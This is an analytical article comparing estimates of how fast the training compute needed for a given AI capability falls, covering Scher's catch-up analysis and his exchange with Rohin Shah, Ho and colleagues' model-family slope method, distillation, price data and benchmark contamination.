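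Suppose $n$ models reach a capability level with the same true compute, and the errors in the logarithms of their compute figures are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. On average, the lowest log figure is $c_n \sigma$ below the true value, where $c_5$ is about 1.16, $c_{10}$ about 1.54 and $c_{20}$ about 1.87. A typical error of a factor of two corresponds to a $\sigma$ of 0.3 OOM, so the lowest of ten compute figures is too low by a factor of 2.9.

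A line starts with only one model, so there is nothing to select from. As more models pass the threshold, choosing the cheapest-looking one produces a larger apparent saving, which looks like progress. If ten models followed within seven months and methods did not improve at all, a line from the first model to the cheapest-looking follower would still fall 6-fold per year.

Early versions of Scher's analysis had this problem. They gave rates of around 200-fold a year because Epoch AI's database had wrong compute figures for a couple of models, including Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B. He then checked some of the models with the most influence on the lines by hand and corrected several figures. This check removes large underestimates but misses most overestimates, because a model whose compute is overestimated appears on a line only if it was the first to reach the threshold.

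Some models really are cheaper than others of the same quality, and the method is meant to select them. Anyone asking how soon a capability becomes affordable wants to know about the most efficient developer, even if that developer relied on distillation.

### Which model came first

Errors at the start of a line have the opposite effect. If the first model to reach a capability level used far more compute than necessary, or its compute figure is too high, the line starts too high and falls too steeply.

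The 45-point line starts with xAI's Grok 3 on 17 February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released about a week later, also passed 45 points. Epoch AI estimates that it used $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, roughly a tenth of the compute of Grok 3. A tenfold fall in a week is a rate of 52 orders of magnitude a year. xAI had used much more compute for a similar score, and Scher acknowledges that methods did not improve by an order of magnitude in that week.

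An example with only two models shows how much the rate depends on the starting point. Suppose the first model used $3.3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP on 17 February 2025, and the last used $10^{24}$ on 10 September. The line between them falls 30,000-fold a year, like the line fitted to the real data. If the line starts instead with a model that used $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP a week later, the rate is about 630-fold. If a developer had released that model on 5 December 2024, the rate would be about 100-fold.

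The December date is realistic. Scher also tracked the price of running models, and because companies publish their prices, those data include closed models with no compute figure. They show when a model first reached each level:

| Threshold | First model with a compute figure | First model with a price |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 23 July 2024 | 13 May 2024 |
| 30 | 24 December 2024 | 12 September 2024 |
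| 35 | 20 January 2025 | 12 September 2024 |
| 40 | 20 January 2025 | 12 September 2024 |
| 45 | 17 February 2025 | 5 December 2024 |

Scher thinks that o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December 2024, would have been the first model at Grok 3's level and plausibly used less compute. If so, Grok 3 would not be on the line, and the line would be less steep. At the bottom of the scale, GPT-3.5 Turbo also has no compute figure. It came out in November 2022 and scores 8.3. GPT-4 therefore starts the lines for 5, 10, 15 and 20 points, although it was probably the first model only at 20, and perhaps also at 10 and 15.

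Leaving out closed models can also make progress look too slow, because some of them would be the lowest-compute models at the end of a trend line. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, from August 2025, has an ECI of 140.9, about the same as gpt-oss-120b at 140.6. Epoch AI gives a compute figure for gpt-oss-120b but not for GPT-5 nano, which is the smallest model of its generation and may have needed much less compute.

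### The exchange with Rohin Shah

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, made the best-known objection to the estimate in the comments on the post. He argued that the results depended mainly on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. He thought many people believe that the developers of both models used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. He expected that without these models, the method would give results like those of earlier research.

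Shah also anticipated the reply that developers soon match a model like Grok 3 with much less compute. He agreed that they do, but wrote that there should then be two estimates, one for catching up with Grok or Llama and one for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini, because a single average describes neither.

Scher replied that he had already tested the influence of single models. For each threshold, he left out one model on the line at a time, recomputed the efficiency frontier, which other models may then join, and refitted the line. The table converts his slopes into yearly factors.

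| Threshold | All models | Lowest rate with one model left out | Highest rate with one model left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 9 | 22 |
| 10 | 70 | 1.2 | 10 million |
| 15 | 11 | 8 | 13 |
| 20 | 9 | 8 | 33 |
| 25 | 210 | 50 | 320 |
| 30 | 17 | 14 | 26 |
| 35 | 26 | 21 | 9,500 |
| 40 | 17 | 9 | 17,000 |
| 45 | 30,000 | 3,300 | 210,000 |

Even the lowest rates are mostly high, and Scher concluded that outliers are not the main reason for his result. Llama 3.1 405B is on only one line, at 25 points, and is not the most influential model there. Leaving out Grok 3 lowers the 45-point rate, but it is still 3.5 OOM a year. When he reran the whole analysis without either model, the weighted mean fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold.

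Shah accepted that his claim was wrong. He noted that EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, which has only 1.2 billion parameters, was also a key point on the 25-point line, and said he had no idea what was going on with it. He still thought the weighted mean had changed a lot for the removal of only two models. He attributed nearly all of the change to Grok 3, so he preferred the median.

The leave-one-out test addresses Shah's specific claim, but its highest rates point to a problem with the starting models. At 40 points, leaving out a single model raises the rate from 17-fold to 17,000-fold. The line normally starts on 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Without R1, the first model at that level is most likely Grok 3, and the slope becomes nearly as steep as at 45 points. The rate at 40 points is therefore reasonable only because DeepSeek published enough to estimate R1's compute. The corresponding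 model at 45 points is probably o1, but OpenAI has published no such information. The leave-one-out test can't detect this gap because o1 was never in the sample.

The 10-point line is fragile for the opposite reason. Its steep fall comes almost entirely from the gap between GPT-4 and the much smaller models that followed it. Without GPT-4, the line falls by only 1.2-fold a year. Scher gets the same result using only confident compute figures, which exclude GPT-4's.

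Shah's wider doubt remains, because he thinks the main problem is the method's sensitivity to choices that should not matter much, which more data would not necessarily fix. He pointed out that the same method gives yearly rates from 1.15-fold to more than 19,000-fold, and up to $2.65 \times 10^{16}$-fold with Grok 4. Scher answered that the spread only means nobody can be confident in the exact number. Most of the low results are still above the 3-fold rate he had believed before.

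They disagree less about the rate itself than this suggests. Shah considers the 16-fold to 26-fold rates at 30, 35 and 40 points reasonable, perhaps slightly high, and thinks 3-fold is too low for catch-up progress. He expects the method to overstate the rate partly because later models are more likely to be tuned to benchmarks and trained to reason at length.

A rounding rule can matter as much as any of these choices. Another reader asked why Claude 3.7 Sonnet was missing from the 50-point line. Artificial Analysis displays its score as 50, but Scher had used the unrounded 49.9. Including the model would start the line in February 2025 instead of August, and the yearly fall in compute, based on Epoch AI's figures, would be roughly 50-fold or more instead of 2-fold. The weighted mean would stay the same, because that threshold has no weight.

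### A check with two Qwen models

Scher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba whose compute he could calculate himself. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct has 72 billion parameters, and Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens. Adding 10% for post-training gives

$$1.1 \times 6 \times (7.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.8 \times 10^{13}) \approx 8.6 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months later. This mixture-of-experts model uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, and he puts its training compute at $7.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, 11 times less than the older model's. With reasoning switched on, it beats the older model on most of the benchmarks he compared. The two base models, before instruction and reasoning training, are about equally capable.

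At 57-fold a year, an 11-fold fall should take 7.1 months, close to the 7.5 months it took. The new model is also better, so the fall at equal capability is somewhat larger than 11-fold. This is good evidence that catch-up progress of around 50-fold a year has happened at least once and isn't just the result of database errors. But Scher chose the pair partly because both models were near the efficiency frontier when Alibaba released them, so this comparison can't show that such rapid progress is typical.

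The new model is also more expensive to use. It produced about 60 million output tokens on the AAII tests, compared with 8.5 million for Qwen2.5-72B. Scher estimates that running the tests cost about \$38 with the new model and \$3.40 with the old one, an 11-fold increase alongside an 11-fold drop in training compute. He thinks this matters little for catastrophic risks, because the cost of running a model on a dangerous task is small for most bad actors. Shah disagreed about economically useful tasks, where he thinks the cost does matter.

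### The forecasts for September 2026

Scher invited bets on his view. Shah declined, saying that only a six- or seven-figure bet would be worth the time needed to settle it, but he agreed to publish his own forecast. Both forecasts start from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which DeepSeek released on 29 September 2025, and which used an estimated $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and scored 65.9 on the AAII. Scher and Shah each predicted how little compute a model that scores 65 would need a year later.

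| | Central forecast (FLOP) | 80% interval (FLOP) | Implied fall in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | $1.9 \times 10^{23}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{22}$ to $1.9 \times 10^{24}$ | 20-fold |
| Shah | $3 \times 10^{23}$ | $6 \times 10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | 13-fold |

Shah added that he was largely deferring to Scher's data, and that he expects this measure to overstate what he would call catch-up progress.

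The forecasts can no longer be checked literally, because the index changed. VentureBeat reported that the top models went from 73 points to 50 or below with version 4.0. Design for Online's *DeepSeek*, a third-party page that cites Artificial Analysis, listed DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp at 32.9 in April 2026, half its original score. In August 2026 the leading model, Claude Opus 5, had 63 points on version 4.1.1, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). On the later version 4.3, Artificial Analysis gave the same model 51 and the leaders 53, so a score of 65 on that version would have been higher than any in the ranking.

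A fairer test is to look for a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The ECI is a more suitable measure for this, and Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* gives the model an ECI of 144. But Epoch AI has no compute estimates for the models that could settle the question, such as the small Qwen 3.5 Flash, which came out in February 2026 and also has an ECI of 144. It does have estimates for large 2026 models such as Kimi K2.5 ($5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ($9.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP), which used more compute than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

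Qwen 3.5 Flash uses about 3 billion parameters per token, like Qwen3-30B-A3B. If Alibaba trained it with a similar amount of compute, about $8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, the compute needed for this capability level fell about 5-fold in five months. This drop is within both 80% intervals but above both central forecasts. It is only weak evidence, because a model trained with less compute may have reached this level by September, or Alibaba may have used far more data for the newer model.

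Capable small models don't settle the question by themselves either. In August 2026 the developer Simon Willison reported that Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52 on the AAII, one point behind a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters. If all 27 billion parameters are active and Alibaba trained the model on 18 trillion tokens, as it did for Qwen2.5, training would have taken $2.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. That is outside both intervals, even though the model is probably much more capable than the forecasts require. To meet Shah's central forecast, Alibaba would have had to train it on fewer than 2 trillion tokens.

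### Estimates from prices

Prices are public, so using them avoids the problem of unknown training compute. Scher applied the same method to the price per million tokens and found a weighted mean of 82-fold a year and a median of 37-fold. The data include closed models, so the lines start with the models that came first. The rates still range from 3-fold at 5 points to 970-fold at 40, so missing models can't be the only reason the compute-based rates vary so much. Epoch AI's price analysis, which he cites, found a similar spread, with rates of 9-fold, 40-fold and 900-fold at three capability levels.

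Price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a model needs, which differed sevenfold between the two Qwen models. Gundlach and colleagues tracked the cost of running whole benchmarks, which fell much more slowly than price per token, by 5-fold to 10-fold a year, or about 3-fold for open-weight models after adjusting for hardware prices. They compare the 3-fold figure with a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency that Saad-Falcon and colleagues found with the hardware held fixed. But that gain took place over two years, from 2023 to 2025, so it is only about 1.8-fold a year.

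The Qwen pair shows that running costs can rise while training compute falls, so a 3-fold rate for running costs doesn't contradict a 16-fold rate for training compute. Scher treats the price evidence as a small reason to lower his estimate.

Using only open-weight models is also a choice of sample. Gundlach and colleagues divide the rate for closed models by the rate for open ones and attribute the ratio to shrinking profit margins. That is reasonable if both groups improved their methods equally fast. But closed models reached the higher capability levels first, so a line through open models starts with a model whose developer already knew the level was possible. The rate for open models therefore leaves out the saving between the first closed model at that level and the first open one. Some of the apparent effect of shrinking margins could be this early saving, in which case 3-fold a year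 is too low for catch-up progress in running costs.

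## Can the effect of compute be measured within families of models?

Developers often release several sizes of a model that share the same methods and training data. Score differences within a family come mostly from compute, so an analyst can measure the compute slope without the bias that efficient followers introduce into a pooled regression. Ho and colleagues did this in their 2025 paper on combining benchmarks, then used the slope to estimate how fast recipes had improved across the industry. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 6-fold a year, a halving time of just under five months.

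### From a slope to a rate

Capability here is a single score that the team inferred from 38 benchmarks. It is the same kind of score as the ECI, on a different scale: GPT-4 has 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. They assume that

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b_m,$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $F_m$ its training compute and $k$ the compute slope. The term $b_m$ is the model's algorithmic quality, which here includes whatever all recipes of the same date have in common. They estimate the rate as follows:

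1. Plot capability against the logarithm of compute within each family, and take the slope of the line.
2. Average the slopes to get one value of $k$.
3. Subtract $k \ln F_m$ from the capability of every other model, which leaves $b_m$.
4. Measure how much $b$ rises in a year, $\Delta b$, among models that set a new record of capability at release.
5. Convert this rise into compute by calculating $\exp(\Delta b/k)$.

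Three families had enough data, and all come from Meta: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The average slope is 0.168, so ten times more compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. Quality rose by 0.297 units a year, which gives

$$\exp\left(\frac{0.297}{0.168}\right) \approx 5.9.$$

The best score rose by about 0.55 units a year over the same period. Better recipes therefore account for roughly half of the improvement at the frontier, and larger runs for the rest.

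Mertens and colleagues give compute a much larger role. They find that compute alone can account for the whole improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the best-scoring models of their first and last periods. Part of the disagreement comes from which models are compared. GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B and had no reasoning training, whereas every model that set a record on Ho's scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

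### Why a lower slope gives a faster rate

The slope enters the calculation twice. A lower $k$ attributes less of the frontier's improvement to larger runs, which leaves more for better recipes. It also means that a developer would need more compute to match any given improvement in recipes. Let $G$ be the yearly rise in the best capability and $h$ the yearly rise in $\ln F$ at the frontier. Then $\Delta b = G - kh$, and the logarithm of the yearly factor is

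$$\frac{\Delta b}{k} = \frac{G}{k} - h.$$

With $G = 0.55$ and compute growing 4.1-fold a year ($h = 1.41$), a slope of 0.20 gives 3.8-fold progress a year, 0.18 gives 5.2-fold and 0.12 gives 24-fold. These are close to the rates that the team found for each family separately:

| Family that supplies the slope | Slope $k$ | Yearly gain in quality | Rate at the capability frontier | Rate at the quality frontier |
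|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.48) | 5-fold (2 to 10) | 8-fold (6 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 (0.05 to 0.47) | 4-fold (1 to 10) | 4-fold (3 to 6) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.49) | 20-fold (7 to 50) | 30-fold (20 to 40) |

Each row applies one family's slope to models from the whole industry, so the table doesn't show that Llama 3.1 improved faster than Llama 2. The bracketed 95% intervals account for the scatter of $b$ around its trend but not for the uncertainty in $k$. Each $k$ comes from a line fitted to four models, so the real uncertainty in each row is larger.

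The average rate may hide an acceleration. When the team let the trend in the best score change slope once, the best fit put the break in April 2024, with the score rising 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. If $k$ stayed at 0.168 and compute kept growing 4.1-fold a year, the formula implies that recipes improved about 2-fold a year before the break and 15-fold a year after it. The break is uncertain, because the same procedure found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

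A low compute slope makes AI progress look less likely to sustain its own acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that this would require one more ECI point to raise research productivity by at least 15%, and that the actual increase is around 9%. The threshold is inversely proportional to the compute slope, because a more efficient recipe adds less capability when the slope is low. With other inputs unchanged, a slope as far below the average as Llama 3.1's would raise the threshold to about 21%. A slope as far above the average as Llama 2's would lower it to about 13%, which is still above the estimated 9%.

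### Twelve models from one developer

The equation needs a single slope $k$ for all models. The intercept $b$ is the capability the line predicts at $\ln F = 0$, a training run of one FLOP, so changing $k$ by only 0.01 shifts the $b$ of a model trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP by 0.58 units, about two years of progress. When an analyst uses the same $k$ for every model, these shifts cancel in comparisons between models, except for the effect of compute growth. They don't cancel if recipes from different years have different slopes, as they would if the benefits of newer methods depended on scale.

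We can't tell from the three families whether this happened. The lines fitted to them suggest that Llama 3.1 gained less from extra compute than Llama 2 did, the opposite of what Gundlach and colleagues found when they compared transformers with LSTMs. But the two Llama lines are fitted to only four points each, so the difference could easily be noise. Ho and colleagues say that they lack the data to test for scale dependence, and assume there is none.

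They are suspicious of the slope from Llama 3.1, but they know of no distillation among its smaller models and have no strong reason to leave the family out. A hidden difference in recipe within the family could explain the slope. Suppose the largest model in a family used 50 times the compute of the smallest, and the true slope was 0.19, the average for the two older families. The measured slope would be 0.12 if the smallest model's recipe was about four times as efficient as the largest one's, with the others in between.

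Even if the smallest model in a family is only twice as efficient as the largest, a true slope of 0.168 appears as 0.134 when the family's compute spans a factor of 32. The estimated rate of progress then rises from about 6-fold to about 15-fold a year. A difference in this direction is plausible because developers can repeat and tune small runs more easily than large ones. Models within a family should vary less than models across a developer's whole output, but Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold spread within developers, so models from the same company aren't equally well made.

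Models in a family can also have a hidden difference in how well their compute is divided between parameters and training data. If a developer trains every size on the same text, the small models get many more tokens per parameter than the large ones, so most sizes don't have the best division. The slope is too steep if the small models get more text than they can use well, and too shallow if the large models get too little.

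The team also applied the families' slope to models of a different kind. The Llama models are ordinary language models from 2023 and 2024, while the record-setters of 2025 are reasoning models, which also learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Extra compute spent on reinforcement learning may raise capability at a different rate. In Epoch AI's essay on software progress, Ho cites work by Khatri and colleagues (2025) in which better reinforcement-learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curves. He also notes that there is little public data on the compute used in post-training. If a developer doesn't report that compute, its effect is mistaken for that of a better recipe, which raises $b$ and the estimated rate.

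### The frontier of capability and the frontier of quality

The 6-fold estimate is based on the models with the highest capability. Ho and colleagues also estimated the rate for the models with the highest $b$ at each date, meaning those that performed best for their compute, whatever their size. That rate is about 9-fold a year, with estimates from 3-fold to 40-fold.

The two estimates differ because the most capable model need not have the best recipe. A developer can set a record with an ordinary recipe and an enormous run, as xAI may have done with Grok 3. If record-setters do this more often in later years, the trend in their quality understates how fast the best available recipes improved. The quality frontier avoids this bias, but it seems the better choice for measuring frontier progress only if its recipes would work equally well in the largest runs. That is doubtful, because some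 of the models with the highest $b$ may be small ones whose advantage would shrink with size. Trends among the most capable models don't require this assumption, since their developers have already used the recipes at that scale.

The quality frontier is also more sensitive to errors in compute figures. Choosing the highest $b$ favours models with underestimated compute, as drawing a line through the models that used the least compute does. A constant bias would raise the frontier without changing its trend. But if the number of models with uncertain compute figures grows, the apparent quality of the best one rises over time even when recipes stay the same.

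The choice of slope affects the result more than the choice between frontiers. The paper also fits one line through all models with known compute, without a date term. This slope is too steep because later models tend to be larger, so it includes some of the gains from better methods. The slope from the regression on compute and date is too shallow, because efficient followers flatten it. The paper doesn't report that slope, but the other two figures imply about 0.12.

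| Source of the slope | Slope $k$ | Yearly gain in quality | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models, compute and date | about 0.12 | 0.37 | 20-fold (7 to 40) |
| Three Llama families, capability frontier | 0.168 | 0.297 | 6-fold |
| All models, compute only, quality frontier | 0.22 | 0.27 | 3.5-fold (2.6 to 4.8) |
| All models, compute only, capability frontier | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7-fold (1.1 to 6.5) |

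The family slope lies between two estimates whose main biases run in opposite directions, which is some evidence for it. The two estimates aren't strict bounds, though, because followers also flatten the compute-only line. The team considers the method with the narrowest interval in the table, from 2.6-fold to 4.8-fold, to be biased. Its interval is narrow because its line uses every model with a compute figure.

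### Checks that don't need a family

Scher objects in a MIRI post that the whole estimate rests on 12 models. Ho and colleagues put their direct comparison of models at equal capability in an appendix because they had too little data for it, and Scher argues that the lack of data is worse with only three families. He has a point about the slope, since one family's value of $k$ can move the estimate from 4-fold to 20-fold. But the direct comparison doesn't clearly have more data. It sorts models into ten overlapping ranges of capability, each 0.3 units wide and containing 6 to 12 models, and draws a line through only those that used less compute than any before them.

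Its median of about 10-fold a year depends partly on two neighbouring ranges with rates of 300-fold and 400-fold. The rates in the other eight run from 2-fold to 40-fold, with a median of 7.5-fold. The ranges are also too wide. At a slope of 0.168, a difference of 0.3 units corresponds to a sixfold difference in compute. A later model at the bottom of a range could therefore use a sixth of the compute of the first model at the top, without any improvement in methods, and the line would show this as progress.

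The team also measured how fast capability rose at roughly fixed compute. They started with a frontier model, collected later models whose compute was within a factor of 1.4 of a reference level, and drew a line through the models that each set a new best. Across 19 reference levels, capability rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4, somewhat higher than the 0.3 units from the main method. These estimates don't depend on a compute slope, but converting them into compute does. With a slope of 0.168, the median is equivalent to about an 11-fold increase in compute a year.

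This check could in principle show whether better methods help large runs more than small ones. The gains are 1.6 units a year near $10^{23}$ FLOP, mostly 0.3 or 0.4 around $10^{24}$, and 1.2 near $4 \times 10^{26}$, where the groups have only three models each. The gains show no visible trend with scale, but the groups are too small to rule one out.

### Should distilled models count?

Ho and colleagues leave distilled models out of their main analysis because they want to relate capability to the compute of the final training run, and some of a distilled model's capability comes from compute spent on its teacher. Scher calls this exclusion "unprincipled" for studying catch-up progress. He argues that developers will by default use existing models to generate training data, as teachers and to help with research, so a follower's real cost already reflects that help. He acknowledges exceptions,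 such as Anthropic reportedly cutting off OpenAI employees' access to Claude.

The disagreement is about whether to count the teacher's compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Suppose another developer uses $4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to distil R1 into a model that matches it. The compute needed for that capability has fallen tenfold if we count only the new run, but has risen slightly, to $4.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, if we also count R1's training. Counting only the new run is right for a developer who can already use R1. Counting both is closer to what a developer at the frontier would face, because no stronger model exists to learn from.

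Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates how much pre-training compute distillation saves. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, the students needed several times less compute to reach their scores on GPQA Diamond, and orders of magnitude less on MATH, a set of competition problems. Ho, who wrote the article, doubts that savings on one benchmark carry over to general ability. He thinks distillation saves several-fold across a broad set of benchmarks, but probably not tenfold.

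The saving also shrinks as the student gets smaller. On AIME, a harder mathematics competition, R1 scores 79.8%, its 32-billion-parameter student 72.6%, and its 1.5-billion-parameter student 28.9%. On MATH, R1 scores 97.3% and the smallest student still scores 83.9%. The compute slope across these students would therefore look much steeper on AIME than on MATH.

If distillation gives a follower a one-time threefold saving on top of the 6-fold annual rate, the compute needed for a capability falls 18-fold in the first year after a frontier model reaches it, and about 10-fold a year on average over two years. These figures are close to Scher's central guess of 20-fold and to the direct comparison's median. The agreement is rough, because the "several-fold" saving could also be twofold or sixfold.

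If this account is right, putting distilled models back into the family analysis should raise the estimated rate, but it barely changes the result. Including them adds a fourth family, Qwen2.5, whose slope of 0.15 lowers the average to 0.1625. The central rate at the capability frontier falls from 6-fold to about 5-fold a year. The rate there is 8-fold with Qwen2.5's slope, 5-fold with Llama's, 3-fold with Llama 2's and 20-fold with Llama 3.1's. At the quality frontier, where distilled models should matter most, the rate from the first Llama family rises from 8-fold to 9-fold, and the rates from the other two don't change.

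This is weaker evidence against an effect of distillation than it seems. Distilled models rarely set capability records, so including them can't change estimates at the frontier much. If distillation saves compute equally for early and late models, it raises the level of quality without changing its trend. Labels of which models are distilled are also unreliable because companies seldom say how they trained a model, so the sample without distilled models probably still contains some. Ho and colleagues note that even OpenAI's o3, which set records, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

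Including a wider range of small models can change the result far more. Mertens and colleagues tracked the least compute any model used to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after adjusting for guessing. Over the period of their data, this minimum fell 50-fold among the ten major developers and almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included. They don't separate distillation from other causes, such as tuning for the benchmark or errors in compute figures. Still, the catch-up rate depends heavily on whose models are included.

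The case for excluding distilled models is stronger when estimating the slope than when estimating how much compute a follower needs. If a family's small models were distilled from its largest one, the family no longer has a single training recipe, so its slope will be too shallow and the estimated rate of frontier progress too high. Distilled models do belong in the data on how much compute a follower needs, which the direct comparison measures without using a slope. Ho and colleagues' exclusion of distilled models therefore suits estimates of frontier progress, and Scher's inclusion of them suits estimates of catch-up progress.

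### Which rate later work needs

Rules that set training compute thresholds should be based on the catch-up rate. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, warns that a compute threshold must fall as methods improve, and that developers may eventually train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor. It quotes rates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At 3-fold, the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls by a factor of ten in about 25 months, and at 60-fold in less than 7. The 3-fold rate comes from the 2024 perplexity study, which excluded distilled models and post-training. It is too slow for this purpose, because a developer trying to stay below a threshold would have no reason to avoid distillation or post-training.

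Calculations of effective compute at the frontier need a rate of algorithmic progress that excludes savings from copying stronger models. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies growth in training compute, about 4-fold a year, by growth in algorithmic efficiency. It mentions the 6-fold estimate of efficiency growth, which would imply that effective compute grows 24-fold a year, but uses a "conservative" 10-fold instead. That 10-fold figure implies that better methods raise efficiency about 2.5-fold a year, close to the estimates from the compute-only slope. Using Scher's 16-fold to 60-fold would give growth in effective compute of 64-fold to 240-fold a year, but most of that would come from savings unavailable to a developer with no stronger model to copy.

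### Little new family data since 2025

Epoch AI's list of its work on software progress goes up to September 2026 and contains no newer estimate based on model families. Ho's best guess of 10-fold a year, from February 2026, is based on existing studies. His essay also lists a late-2025 estimate of 3-fold a year by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, with an interval from 2-fold to 40-fold.

In the newest contrasting evidence, which comes from experiments, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates algorithmic progress at about 1.6-fold a year when training data and model size stay the same. The family method can't hold either fixed. Its 0.297 units a year include better data, post-training and any gain that appears only in larger models, so a rate of 6-fold doesn't contradict 1.6-fold. If both are right, most of the measured gain comes from something other than improved training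 methods at a given size.

More families would help, especially from other developers and at larger scales, but suitable ones may be getting rarer. Llama 4 would have been the natural next family from Meta. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained some of the Llama 4 models by codistillation, in which a smaller model learns alongside a much larger one that is still in training. Part of the smaller models' scores comes from the larger run, so a line fitted to the family doesn't measure what compute adds to a fixed recipe.

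## How much do benchmark choice and contamination change the answer?

All the methods so far use the scores that developers and testers report. If scores rise over time for reasons other than capability, each method counts the rise as a saving in training compute.

### From points to compute

Suppose scores drift upwards by $d$ points a year because, for example, more and more test questions end up in training data. In the simple regression on compute and date, the yearly gain at fixed compute becomes $b+d$ instead of $b$, and the estimated rate becomes

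$$r' = \frac{b+d}{k} = r + \frac{d}{k}.$$

If the compute slope is 10 points per OOM, the true rate is 0.5 OOM a year and scores drift up by 2 points a year, the estimate is 0.7 OOM a year. That is 5-fold a year instead of 3.2-fold, or a halving time of 5.2 months instead of 7.2. The same drift biases the estimate more when the slope is shallower. At 5 points per OOM, it adds 0.4 OOM a year instead of 0.2, and the estimate rises to 8-fold a year.

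If every model in the sample scores 10 points too high, only the intercept changes, so constant inflation doesn't bias the estimate of progress. A jump in inflation partway through the sample does. Suppose every model from the second half of a sample has $J$ extra points. If release dates are spread evenly across $T$ years and don't depend on compute, the jump has the same effect on the regression as a drift of $1.5J/T$ points a year. A 6-point jump halfway through a three-year sample is therefore equivalent to a drift of 3 points a year.

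### Differences between perplexity tests

Ho and colleagues used the same three test texts throughout their 2024 study, but the papers they drew on did not all run the tests the same way. Ho and colleagues list the main differences and how much each typically changes perplexity. They estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by around 10%, so the last column of the table gives each effect in years of progress.

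| Difference | Effect on perplexity | Equivalent years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia and other high-quality text in the training data | from 8.27 to 5.59 in one reimplementation of GPT-3 | 3.7 |
| Sub-word tokens instead of whole words | about 30% lower in an LSTM from before GPT-2 | 3.4 |
| Undoing formatting quirks in the test text | about 10% lower | 1 |
| Larger stride | about 10% higher | −1 |

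Whether a model trained on Wikipedia affects its perplexity, because two of the three test texts consist of Wikipedia articles. GPT-2 came out when developers had moved to large general datasets but often left Wikipedia out, so its perplexity is worse than it would otherwise have been. The effect on the overall trend could be in either direction, because many of the earliest models trained only on the benchmark's own training text, which probably resembles the test text more closely than anything in a general dataset.

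The one-time switch from whole words to sub-word pieces came around the time of the first GPT model, and Ho and colleagues say it could exaggerate progress from then on. Stride is how far an evaluator moves the model's window along the test text between readings. A large stride saves computation but leaves more tokens with little text before them, and evaluators adopted larger strides as models grew. The resulting penalty raises the estimated rate of progress if it mainly follows model size, because it flattens the compute slope, and lowers the rate if it mainly follows date.

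Context length, the amount of preceding text a model can use, has also grown. Ho and colleagues combined published relations between context length and loss with data on context growth. They estimate that longer contexts reduce loss each year by 10% to 60% as much as better methods do. If the fitted rate includes all of this effect, removing it would lengthen the preprint's halving time from 8.4 months to between 9 and 21 months. But they suggest that the ability to handle long texts is largely a product of better algorithms. That is reasonable when a new method makes long contexts practical, but not when an evaluator just gave a newer model a longer window.

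Ho and colleagues argue that their result holds despite all these problems, because a 10% fall in perplexity every year is much larger than any plausible yearly change in how researchers run the test on average. This argument is strong for small inconsistencies but weaker for a large one-time change. If every model had switched to sub-word tokens halfway through the eleven years of data, the jump formula would give a drift of about 0.05 in loss a year, nearly half the estimated gain. Without that drift, the halving time would be about 16 months.

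The actual bias is probably much smaller, because most models in the sample tested on the same text have vocabularies of similar size. Typical sizes are 10,000 tokens for Penn Treebank, 22,000 for WikiText-2 and 268,000 for WikiText-103. Adding a term for vocabulary size moved the estimate only to 8.0 months, but the similarity within each text weakens this check, because the term mostly captures differences between the texts.

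### How the indexes combine benchmarks

Perplexity captures little of the gain from post-training, so recent estimates use capability indexes instead. If the ten benchmarks in the AAII version behind the MIRI estimate count equally, a model that gains 30 points on one benchmark and nothing on the others gains 3 points on the index. If each OOM of compute adds 10 points, that gain counts as a twofold saving in compute. Benchmarks that nearly all models pass or nearly all fail barely affect the differences between models, so most of the measured progress at any given time comes from the few in between.

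The framework behind the ECI, which also produced the 6-fold estimate from model families, infers how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is at the same time. In their 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues assume that

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

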